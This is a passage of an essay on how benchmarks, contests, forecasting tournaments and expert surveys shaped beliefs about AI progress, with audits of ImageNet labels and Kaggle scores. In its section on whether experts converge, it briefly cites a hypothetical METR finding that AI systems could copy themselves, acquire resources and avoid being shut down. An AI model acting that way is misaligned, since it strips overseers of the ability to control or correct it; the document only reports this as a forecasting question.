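ImageNet offers a better comparison. Vision researchers doubted for another year or so that neural networks would be good at object detection, though they had the same hardware for detection as for naming objects and the same companies were hiring them. Cheap computing made good results possible, but researchers were convinced about each task only when they saw good results on that task. Those results didn't all have to come from a scheduled contest, since much of the early evidence on detection came from a paper that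 used a standing benchmark.

Most industry money came too late to explain the first converts. Google Brain existed before the 2012 result, but Google bought Geoffrey Hinton's company and Facebook opened its AI laboratory afterwards. Money better explains how large the change became. By Koch and Peterson's figures, the US government spent over $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. The contest led to part of that spending, so money and the contest are not separate causes.

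None of the contests explains how widely neural networks have spread since. *From inference to prediction* (2026) finds that since 2015 the number of papers using deep learning has grown faster than total output in all four broad domains it covers, including the health and social sciences. The number using ordinary regression has stagnated or grown more slowly than total output. Few social scientists probably switched because of ImageNet, a contest in identifying objects in photographs. Free software and cheap computing are more likely reasons.

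Escalante and Kruchinina (2023), in *Academic Competitions*, conclude that the ImageNet challenge was a "catalyst and solid test bed" for advances in neural networks but did not itself produce them. The comparisons support that. Without the contest, vision researchers would probably still have adopted neural networks, perhaps a year or several years later.

### Do contests narrow a field?

Koch and Peterson mainly criticize what happened after 2013. They call AI research a "monoculture" because it pursues one approach very efficiently and neglects the others. When a paper needs a record score to get into a good conference, they argue, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". Their main evidence is publication counts, which show that work on other approaches stopped growing just as the field began to grow rapidly.

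They also describe how tables of final accuracy have largely replaced plots of accuracy against the number of training examples. Those plots appeared often in 1990s papers, and a method that learned from little data could stand out in them. In the AIhub interview *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Koch discusses a related study, which found that researchers working on a given task increasingly relied on the same few datasets. Reliance on a few datasets is now a common complaint. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) repeats it in a review of the literature, and Raji, Bender and colleagues, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, object that researchers treat a few datasets such as ImageNet as if they represented vision or language as a whole.

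One reply is that the field narrowed because one method was better. In 2017 the researchers Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht used an award speech to compare deep learning to alchemy, because nobody could explain why it worked. Yann LeCun answered that preferring weaker methods because there is a theory about them is like looking for lost keys under a street light. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* says of the tests themselves that, by the usual rules of statistics, they "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did".

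Koch and Peterson's own history suggests that contests don't narrow a field by themselves. Machine learning researchers competed on shared tests for about 25 years before 2012, while several approaches flourished because none was clearly the most accurate. The field narrowed when one approach, deep learning, could be reliably improved with more data and computing. Koch and Peterson accept that this mattered too, and a later version of their work, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes benchmarks and deep learning as reinforcing each other.

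The task and the scoring also affect how much a contest narrows the range of methods in a field. The Netflix Prize rewarded variety because blending different models improved the score. The winning entry in the 2020 Walmart contest used decision trees, a family of methods that deep learning had supposedly displaced. In CASP, by contrast, most entrants now build on AlphaFold. A field whose contests all used one kind of task would be more likely to narrow than one whose contests used many.

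*Position* (2026) proposes judging machine learning papers by their ideas, with experiments designed to test each one, and giving much less weight to small gains on a leaderboard. That would protect unusual work, but only if reviewers can recognise a good idea. AI research had a similar system before 1987, in which DARPA gave large grants to a few leading laboratories and mostly left them alone. According to a history DARPA commissioned, the agency's managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work, and at meetings they relied on the speakers' "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness".

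## Surveys and forecasting tournaments: expert beliefs measured directly

Nobody seems to have polled researchers before each round of any of the four contests. The nearest exceptions are Mohammed AlQuraishi's published forecasts about proteins and a remark in Netflix's rules that a 10% improvement was achievable. Much of the other evidence of what people had expected comes from their recollections after they knew the result.

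A dated forecast avoids that problem, and anyone can score it. A common score is the squared error

(p − o)²

where p is the probability given to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Someone who gives 10% to an event scores 0.81 if it happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. One bad score proves little, since events with a 10% chance do happen one time in ten, so judging a forecaster takes many questions.

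IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored a tournament from 2011 to 2015 that scored forecasters in roughly this way. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the tournament showed that tracking accuracy can identify people who do much better than simple baselines. Generalists with such a record are now called superforecasters.

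### The 2022 tournament and the Mathematical Olympiad

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people. About half were superforecasters and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics. They first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in online groups. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

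By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of contest mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams | 25% | 7.2% |
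| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The Olympiad is the only one of these that resembles a scheduled contest. It has taken place almost every year since 1959 and gives school students six new problems worth seven points each. The problems stay secret until the contest, so nobody can train a system on the answers. Contestants must write full proofs, which markers check for gaps and errors. But the Olympiad has no official ranking of machines, and a company whose system does badly does not have to disclose the result.

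In July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that a year later dots-note-3.0, the lightest of three models in a family from the Chinese social media company RedNote, scored all 42. The Bahraini newspaper Al-Bilad reported that a Huawei model also got a perfect score. AI systems therefore went from a gold that forecasters had thought very unlikely to perfect scores in 12 months.

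Bayes' rule shows how much the 2025 result should change one's trust in the two groups. The experts gave it 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so someone who had trusted both equally on AI should now favour the experts by 3.7 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives

(21.4 / 9.3) × (25 / 7.2) × (43.5 / 20.1) × (8.6 / 2.3) ≈ 65

That figure is much too high because all four outcomes resulted from better language models, so the outcomes are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

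The experts may also have done better on AI because they expected fast progress in general. They did worse on climate technology, where progress was slow. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Across all the scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Individual members of both groups did no better than a rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. This reflects less badly on them than it might seem, because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. A rule that predicts no change does well on such questions but badly on the rare ones where something important happens.

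### Forecasts of benchmark scores, 2021 to 2026

In August 2021 the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid for forecasts of the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. The best score on MATH, one of the four, was 6.9% at the time. The forecasters, recruited through the platform Hypermind, expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. They expected 57.1% on MMLU, and the result was 67.5%. Their forecast for video recognition was closer. Progress was slower than they expected on a test of whether image recognition could withstand deliberately misleading changes to pictures.

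Google researchers published the 50.3% result, from a model called Minerva, on the day the forecasts came due. If they had waited a day, the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic about MATH. A standing benchmark has no deadline, so the best score on a given date depends partly on when laboratories choose to publish. A scheduled contest removes this luck by making everyone submit at the same time.

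In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored the second year's forecasts. He had registered his own this time, and they were good. The true MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the true MMLU score at the 66th. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better, but Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU.

A year earlier, Steinhardt had thought that AI experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. Now the experts looked better than the superforecasters. He suspects that effort explains part of the difference, because his earlier impression came from hallway conversations, while the new forecasts were formal and carried a small reward for accuracy. If he is right, casual remarks, which make up much of the evidence about belief before the four contests, are a poor guide to what experts would predict after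 careful thought.

Minerva's test result also changed forecasts, because it appeared while the 2022 tournament was under way. In the first stage, superforecasters gave a 5% chance that any system would score above 55% on MATH in 2024. Minerva had already nearly reached that score. The superforecasters had raised their forecasts a great deal by the final stage, and one participant, citing the 2022 result, wrote, "I take that as a warning to not underestimate future progress". The experts' first forecasts had been higher, possibly because more of them had already heard about Minerva.

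*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey in which something similar happened. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people forecast what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. One question covered FrontierMath, a set of problems that usually take expert mathematicians hours or days. The best score was 2% when the survey opened. In December, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 24%, already above the median forecast for the end of 2025. People who answered after the announcement gave much higher forecasts.

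The later respondents were different people from the earlier ones, so some of the difference may come from who replied late. But o3's score is by far the most likely cause, because the jump was large and appeared on the question that the announcement was about. The forecasters reacted strongly even though OpenAI had paid for the creation of FrontierMath and had access to all but 50 of its problems and solutions.

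By the end of 2025 the median forecasts had turned out as follows, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*:

| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 matches an expert's reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
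| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasts were much better than those of 2021, but they came from an unusual group. Most had heard of the survey through its organisers' newsletter or posts on X, and half of the group expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They knew the field and correctly expected it to move fast, but they still underestimated revenue by almost half.

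The survey also shows why good benchmark forecasts may not settle larger disputes, since a score that both sides predicted gives neither a reason to change its view. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate overall as those who expected them later. Epoch AI points out that a person can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is decades away, because they doubt that the scores mean much.

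Forecasters were too cautious again in 2026. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, based on the time a human expert would need. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a survey that opened on 20 April and asked for the longest time horizon, at 80% success, that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest so far was an hour and a half. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. It also reports that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was most of the increase that the panel had expected by the end of the year.

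### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest surveys of AI researchers are mainly about the distant future. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare three survey waves in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In each wave, researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when machines would be able to do every job.

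| Survey | Even chance of machines doing every task | Even chance of machines doing every job |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The two questions mean nearly the same thing, since a job is a collection of tasks, yet the answers differ by about 70 years or more. The answers also depended on how the question was framed. In 2023, the half of respondents who named the year by which they would give a 50% chance put human-level AI 17 years away, while the half who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The 2047 figure is therefore not a precise measure of what AI researchers believe.

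The change between waves is more reliable, because the wording hardly changed. Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which respondents expected machines to do every task as well as humans moved by one year. In that time AlphaFold2 won CASP and convinced protein specialists within days. The result may have changed how other AI researchers thought about proteins, but it didn't visibly change when they expected human-level machines. This is reasonable, since predicting protein structures was one narrow task and few people's doubts about general AI depended on it.

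The date then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, prominent researchers signed public letters about the dangers of AI, and governments began to discuss regulation. Any of these could have contributed, and no scheduled contest stands out among the possible causes. The estimates for particular tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was one year. If researchers had been reacting mainly to a few test results, one might expect large changes for the tasks tested and a smaller one for AI as a whole.

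The respondents also changed between waves. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, although Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the added venues held similar opinions to the rest. An older survey shows that the choice of respondents can matter. Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, report answers from 2012 and 2013, just after AlexNet's win. The median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2040 among people at a conference on general AI, and 2050 among the most cited AI researchers. Both dates are earlier than the 2016 survey's 2061, but the gap is more likely due to different samples and definitions than to experts becoming more pessimistic while deep learning was taking over the field.

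### Asking the same people again

In the summer of 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying the same panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years, which avoids the problem of changing samples. One of the first questions was how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

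The institute repeated the question nine months later, in April and May 2026. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Nearly three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, even though AI progressed very rapidly between the two surveys.

The Forecasting Research Institute does not attribute this change to any one event, and its survey can't show whether the Olympiad results contributed. The panel's first wave ran from June to August 2025, and the first gold-medal results came out in July, so the first answers don't reliably measure opinion before the results. To isolate a contest's effect, the institute would have to survey the panel just before the results and again just after.

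Question wording has caused trouble here as well. In one early question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of panelists would eventually describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid, then reported the answers as the probabilities of each outcome. The two can differ because someone who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect a quarter of their colleagues to call it rapid. Comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that readers pointed out the mistake and the institute corrected its report.

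### The AI Futures Project's revision of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes its forecasts every few months and explains what changed them. Its 2026 updates therefore show which evidence a small group of well-informed forecasters took most seriously.

In April the main evidence was still a benchmark. METR's time horizons had been growing faster than the group expected, so Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also changed his view of what a given score would mean. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had impressed him, and he lowered the time horizon he thought AI would need to automate coding, from three years to one. His median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

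By August the group wanted to depend less on time horizons, though its forecast dates hardly changed. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to automated coding, or whether any finite one would. They preferred estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers' work, because it is clearer how large a speed-up full automation would imply.

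The large revision came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. On a multiplicative scale, 80% of a doubling is

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

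Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was under 4% in even the group's most aggressive model. All the authors now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Before the revision, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They name METR's report as the biggest single reason for revising their forecasts.

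METR's estimate has almost none of the features that make a scheduled contest convincing. It covers one company, has no competing entrants and rests partly on judgement. METR would not have been surprised if the true overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI's share is still 80%, AI alone was multiplying the pace by between 1.2 and 2.4. The bottom of that range would give much less reason for a drastic revision.

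But the estimate measured almost exactly what the forecasters wanted to know. How soon AI can take over AI research depends on how much it already speeds that research up. Benchmark scores are more precise, but relating them to that question takes several doubtful inferences. The forecasters accepted the rougher measurement because, in the terms of the earlier calculation, they put *a*, the probability that a test represents the goal, much higher for METR's estimate than for any benchmark.

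Besides METR's figure, the revision draws on extrapolations of several trends, including Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research it had automated. Most of these simple extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but they share some of their data, much of it from the same company, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. A faster timetable seems justified, but its exact dates depend heavily on how well METR judged one laboratory.

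The AI Futures Project has a fair record so far. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion in 2025, when the AI 2027 scenario had predicted $18 billion. In August the group judged that events were moving 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Its new forecasts come due soon, so by the end of 2027 anyone can check whether it was right to give METR's estimate so much weight.

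### Do experts who disagree converge?

The 2022 tournament was partly a test of whether people with opposing views would change one another's minds, and its organisers rewarded participants for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. Participants mostly didn't persuade one another about long-term risks. After months of discussion, superforecasters and experts still disagreed substantially about how dangerous the coming century would be.

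The later scoring did not show whom to believe either. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the short-term questions, using results from 2024 and 2025, with their estimates of long-term risk by 2100. The correlations were close to zero, and every side of the disagreement about long-term risk included good short-term forecasters.

The gap between experts' and superforecasters' ratings of AI's general importance fell from 0.36 points to 0.17 on the panel's scale in nine months, mainly because the superforecasters moved towards the experts. In 2022 superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts did, but on some questions they now expect faster progress. By May 2026 their median date for a model completing eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. They may have raised their expectations after underestimating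 benchmark scores for years, though the institute did not test this explanation.

In 2023 the institute asked more directly which results would change people's minds. It had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spend eight weeks reading, discussing and forecasting. The two groups' estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 were roughly 20 percentage points apart, and neither group moved much towards the other. The participants then said how they would revise their estimates if various events happened by 2030.

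One of the most informative possible events was a finding by METR that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. This would make the worried group more worried and move the sceptics a little in the same direction. But taking into account how likely each side thought the finding was, the institute expected that learning the result would close the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. Even if both sides accepted the result, they could still disagree about whether such abilities would lead to disaster.

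## Re-tests and audits: did the winning scores hold up?

Experts who changed their minds after a contest assumed that the winning scores were sound. Researchers have since checked those scores by testing old methods on new examples of the same kind, looking for mistakes in the answer key, and seeing whether the winners also do well on other tasks. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues drew on 107 papers about testing machine learning and made a similar distinction between internal validity, which means a result holds on the test's own terms, and external validity, which means it carries over to the wider task.

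Most of the re-tests concern ImageNet, because its pictures stayed public after the contest ended. CASP re-tests returning winners in every round anyway.

### A second ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs with about the same upload dates from Flickr, a photo-sharing site that ImageNet's makers had also used. They showed crowd workers grids of 48 photographs and asked them to pick out those containing a given kind of object. At least ten workers saw each photograph, and the share who picked it was its "selection frequency". The group then chose ten photographs per category, 10,000 in all, so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original set.

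They ran more than 60 models on both sets, including AlexNet and a model that used a version of the hand-designed features AlexNet had beaten. The table gives top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which a model's single best guess matches the label.

| Model | Old photographs | New photographs | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
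| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Hand-designed features | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

Accuracy typically fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the re-test, but the models' ranking hardly changed. When models were allowed five guesses per image, the best model's accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

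In the re-test, AlexNet's lead over hand-designed features shrank only from 21.4 points to 19.9. Both figures exaggerate the lead, because the group running the re-test had to write its own version of the older method, and that version did much worse than the published one. But nothing in the re-test suggests that AlexNet won in 2012 because of the particular photographs it was tested on.

### Why the scores fell

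Recht and colleagues split the fall in accuracy into three parts:

fall = gain from tuning to the old photographs + extra difficulty of the new ones + chance

Chance can't explain much of the difference, since 10,000 photographs give a 95% margin of error of about one point. Tuning was a more plausible explanation. The group had modelled its test on ImageNet's validation set, whose labels are public, and researchers had used that set for years to choose between versions of their models.

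If tuning were the main cause, later models should have lost more, because their designers had had longer to adapt to the old photographs. In fact they lost slightly less. The results lie close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scored 60% on the old photographs should get 46.4% on the new ones, and a model that scored 80% should get 68.6%. A 20-point lead therefore grows to about 22 points. The group found a stronger version of the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures that researchers had probably tuned their models to even more. Tuning could still explain part of the drop in scores if it had raised every model's score by the same amount.

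The difficulty of the photographs explains the results better. When the group instead chose the photographs that workers had picked most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the old set, compared with 11.8 points lower on the matched set. Both new sets came from the same pool, and the group had checked the labels by hand. The choice of photographs thus made a difference of about 14 points, about the same as the gap between the worst and best networks developed after AlexNet.

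It was still odd that the matched photographs were harder, since workers had picked them as often as the old ones. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced this to noise in the selection frequencies, the share of workers who picked each photograph. Suppose 60% of people would accept a photograph as showing a throne. If ten workers see it, there is a 17% chance that at least eight will pick it, which makes it look clearer than it is. ImageNet's makers had already discarded most doubtful photographs, but the new pool contained many. A new photograph with eight votes was therefore more likely than an old one to be a doubtful photograph that had reached eight by chance.

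Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each photograph and got an average selection frequency of 85.2% for the old set and 80.7% for the new one. After correcting for this difference, they could not explain 3.6 ± 1.5 of the 11.7 points lost. Recht and colleagues had concluded that networks struggle even with photographs very like the familiar ones. That conclusion now looks too pessimistic, because people also found the new photographs less clear.

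Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, blame much of the fall on photographs that show several listed objects but have only one official label. When they gave each of 315 models one guess per valid label for each photograph, the gap between the old and new sets shrank substantially. However, they cite an earlier estimate that such photographs make up 30.0% of the old set and 34.4% of the new one. If that were the only difference between the sets, it could explain at most 4.4 points of the fall.

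All these explanations leave the ranking of the models unchanged. *Datasets* concludes that a statement such as "image classification is 95% accurate" has no definite truth value, because the number depends so heavily on the pictures. The chapter also supports shared tests, because if each group had collected its own photographs, even by the same careful recipe, differences between the photographs would have made it hopeless to compare the methods.

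### Public and final scores on Kaggle

Kaggle's contests allow a cleaner test for tuning. Like Netflix, Kaggle splits each test set at random into one part for the public leaderboard and one for the final ranking. The two parts are equally hard, apart from chance differences, so a drop from the public score to the final one suggests that entrants tuned their models to the public part.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compares public and private scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. In most of the 34 contests that used plain accuracy, the average gap was within two points. The gaps went in either direction about equally often, as expected from chance. Even a contest with 35,247 submissions had no large gap. The best tenth of submissions had probably adapted most to the public score, and in one of the four largest contests their public scores were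 about one point too high. A stricter statistical test found more gaps than chance would explain, but they were usually too small to matter.

Five contests had larger gaps, and each had a flaw in its design. One had not split its data truly at random. Three had a public or final part of only 90 to 209 examples. The fifth had about 4,000 examples, but all were brain recordings from just seven people. The study suggests using at least 10,000 test examples as protection. It covers only contests in which entrants sorted examples into categories, which excludes tasks like predicting film ratings. However, Liao and colleagues list the Netflix Prize among the tests on which researchers have found little or no overfitting.

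Nearly 2,000 people entered a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team leading the public ranking had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to improve its public score, and it finished eighth. When researchers repeatedly resampled the test data, the winner's first place was secure, but the second and third teams were close enough that they could have swapped places.

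On Kaggle, the scores held up well, but some of the top places changed because the leading entrants were so close together that a tiny change could reorder them. On the new ImageNet photographs, the scores didn't hold up but the ranking did. The models' scores ranged from 21% to 83%, and most of the gaps between them were too wide for a change of photographs to reverse. A ranking is therefore more trustworthy than a score when the test data change, but only where the gaps are large.

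### The Baidu breach of 2015

ImageNet's organisers kept their test server open between the yearly contests and allowed each team two submissions a week. In May 2015 they noticed that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had been exceeding the limit. According to ImageNet (2015), the team had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, when the rules would have allowed about 48 submissions. The team made more than 40 submissions in one five-day period in March.

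*Deep Image* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2015) had reported Baidu's result as a new record, a top-5 error of 4.58%. Google had 4.82% and Microsoft 4.94%. Baidu's lead over Google was 0.24 percentage points, or 240 photographs in 100,000.

Nobody knows how much of that lead came from the extra submissions, but the effect of picking the luckiest entry can be roughly estimated. The standard error at this level is about 0.066 points, so if a team submits 200 equally good entries with independent noise, the best will look about 0.18 points better than it is. Baidu's entries were probably very similar, and if their noise had a correlation of 0.9, the gain would be only about 0.06 points, or a quarter of the lead. The organisers pointed out that the team could also have used the test results to decide which ideas to pursue, and this estimate leaves out that advantage.

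The organisers said the results were not directly comparable with other teams' and asked Baidu not to submit entries for any of the contest's tasks for 12 months. The team apologised for what it called a mistake and added a note to its paper. According to AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015), Baidu reportedly dismissed the team's leader, Ren Wu, who told the news outlet Enterprise Technology, "We didn't break any rules".

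The breach undermined the conclusion that Baidu had the best system. But it gave little reason to doubt that networks in general had reached an error of about 5%, because Google and Microsoft had reported nearly the same figure, and Microsoft won that year's contest with a lower one.

### Mistakes in the answer key

The re-tests described so far rely on the official labels. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained people relabel all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, with suggestions from several AI models. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the photographs showed objects from more than one category, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories.

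The 2017 winner missed the official label in only 2.25% of photographs, even though it had to give an answer for every one. If the contest's hidden photographs included the same 3.8% with no right answer, the winner must have matched a wrong official label in at least 1.5% of all the hidden photographs. Presumably it had learned some of the labellers' habits from the training data.

Other audits give different figures for how many labels are wrong, so nobody can say exactly what a perfect score would be. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared the new labels with an audit from 2020 and found that the two agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of photographs. By Guo's count, 11.1% of the labels are wrong according to the newer audit and 15.7% according to the older one. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) mentions an estimate of about 20%.

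Volkov and colleagues also scored ten current models against the old and new labels, leaving out the photographs with no valid category. These are the top seven:

| Model | Old labels | New labels | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.33% | 91.38% | 1 | 1 |
| EffNet-L2 | 89.82% | 90.52% | 2 | 2 |
| EffNetV2 | 87.07% | 88.23% | 3 | 5 |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.74% | 88.99% | 4 | 3 |
| DINOv3 | 86.49% | 87.69% | 5 | 7 |
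| SigLIP2 | 85.82% | 88.43% | 6 | 4 |
| SigLIP | 84.87% | 87.86% | 7 | 6 |

The top two models kept their places, while the next five, which had been within about two points of one another, changed order. Part of every gain came from easier marking, because the new labels accept any listed object in the photograph. But the three SigLIP models, which learned by matching pictures with text, gained more than the four trained on ImageNet's own labels. General-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 gained five or six points and still came last. On photographs that each showed only one kind of object and had the wrong official label, GPT-5.4 was right 46% of the time and EVA-02 36%. Some models had evidently scored points under the old labels by repeating the labels' mistakes.

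ImageNet's official score understated how good the models were, but it was still a useful guide to which were better. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), removing wrongly labelled photographs left the top five of 34 models unchanged. On those photographs alone, correcting the labels changed the order drastically, and smaller models tended to do better than larger ones. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 900 models and found that those with higher official accuracy also made a smaller share of severe errors.

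Wrong labels matter more as models improve, because they make up more of the remaining errors. Guo examined the 1,892 photographs that 66 classifiers all got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label, and only 11% were correctly labelled and showed a single kind of object. Some researchers build harder tests by keeping the examples that current models fail, which can fill the test with labelling mistakes. On one such test, ImageNet-Hard, correcting the labels of the photographs taken from ImageNet moved models in the top ten by up to two places.

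### Older methods, properly tuned

After the Netflix Prize popularized matrix factorization, researchers kept publishing recommendation methods that appeared to beat it. Liao and colleagues report that most of the advances claimed over several years disappeared under closer scrutiny. In re-runs they cite, a well-tuned matrix factorization model with some carefully chosen extra inputs outperformed all the newer methods, including neural networks. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* describes similar results.

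When a claim that one method beats another fails a re-test, the usual cause is that some methods were tuned more carefully than others. Contests reduce this problem because every method has an entrant who wants it to win. This probably explains why Netflix Prize contestants' belief by 2009 that matrix factorization was the best single kind of model survived re-testing better than many claims in later papers.

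Other fields show the same pattern as recommendation research. Liao and colleagues report that a document-search method published in 2004 still outperformed every neural approach developed up to 2019. On ImageNet, small adjustments raised the accuracy of an established network, ResNet-50, by four percentage points in 2018 and put it ahead of newer models. A ranking compares finished systems, so experts may be wrong to credit a win to a system's main idea.

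### Does the score measure what people say it measures?

Psychologists face this question with intelligence tests and call it construct validity. Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt the psychologists' procedure to machine learning. A researcher states the conclusion precisely, lists the assumptions needed to reach it from the score, gathers evidence for and against each assumption, and narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports. They note that Salaudeen and colleagues proposed a similar approach for general-purpose AI in 2025.

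AlexNet's rank was better evidence than its score. The score shows what share of objects computers could recognise only if the photographs were typical and the labels correct, and the re-tests are strong evidence against both assumptions. The rank is a reason to prefer convolutional networks as long as models keep the same order on other pictures. They did on the new photographs, and Recht and colleagues also cite Kornblith and colleagues, who retrained networks for other image collections and found that those with better ImageNet scores usually did better there too.

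Rankings become less reliable when the models or the task differ more. Volkov and colleagues cut out every labelled object in the photographs and tested eight models on the pieces. EVA-02, the best on whole photographs, fell from 91% to 58% and came seventh. Gemma 4, a general-purpose model that had been last by a wide margin, got 60%. Many of the pieces were tiny, and people would also struggle to recognise them without the rest of the scene. When the researchers used larger pieces that showed more of the surroundings, EVA-02 came third, about a point behind the leader. The ImageNet ranking is therefore a safe guide for choosing a model to name the main object in a photograph, but not for choosing one to identify small objects out of context.

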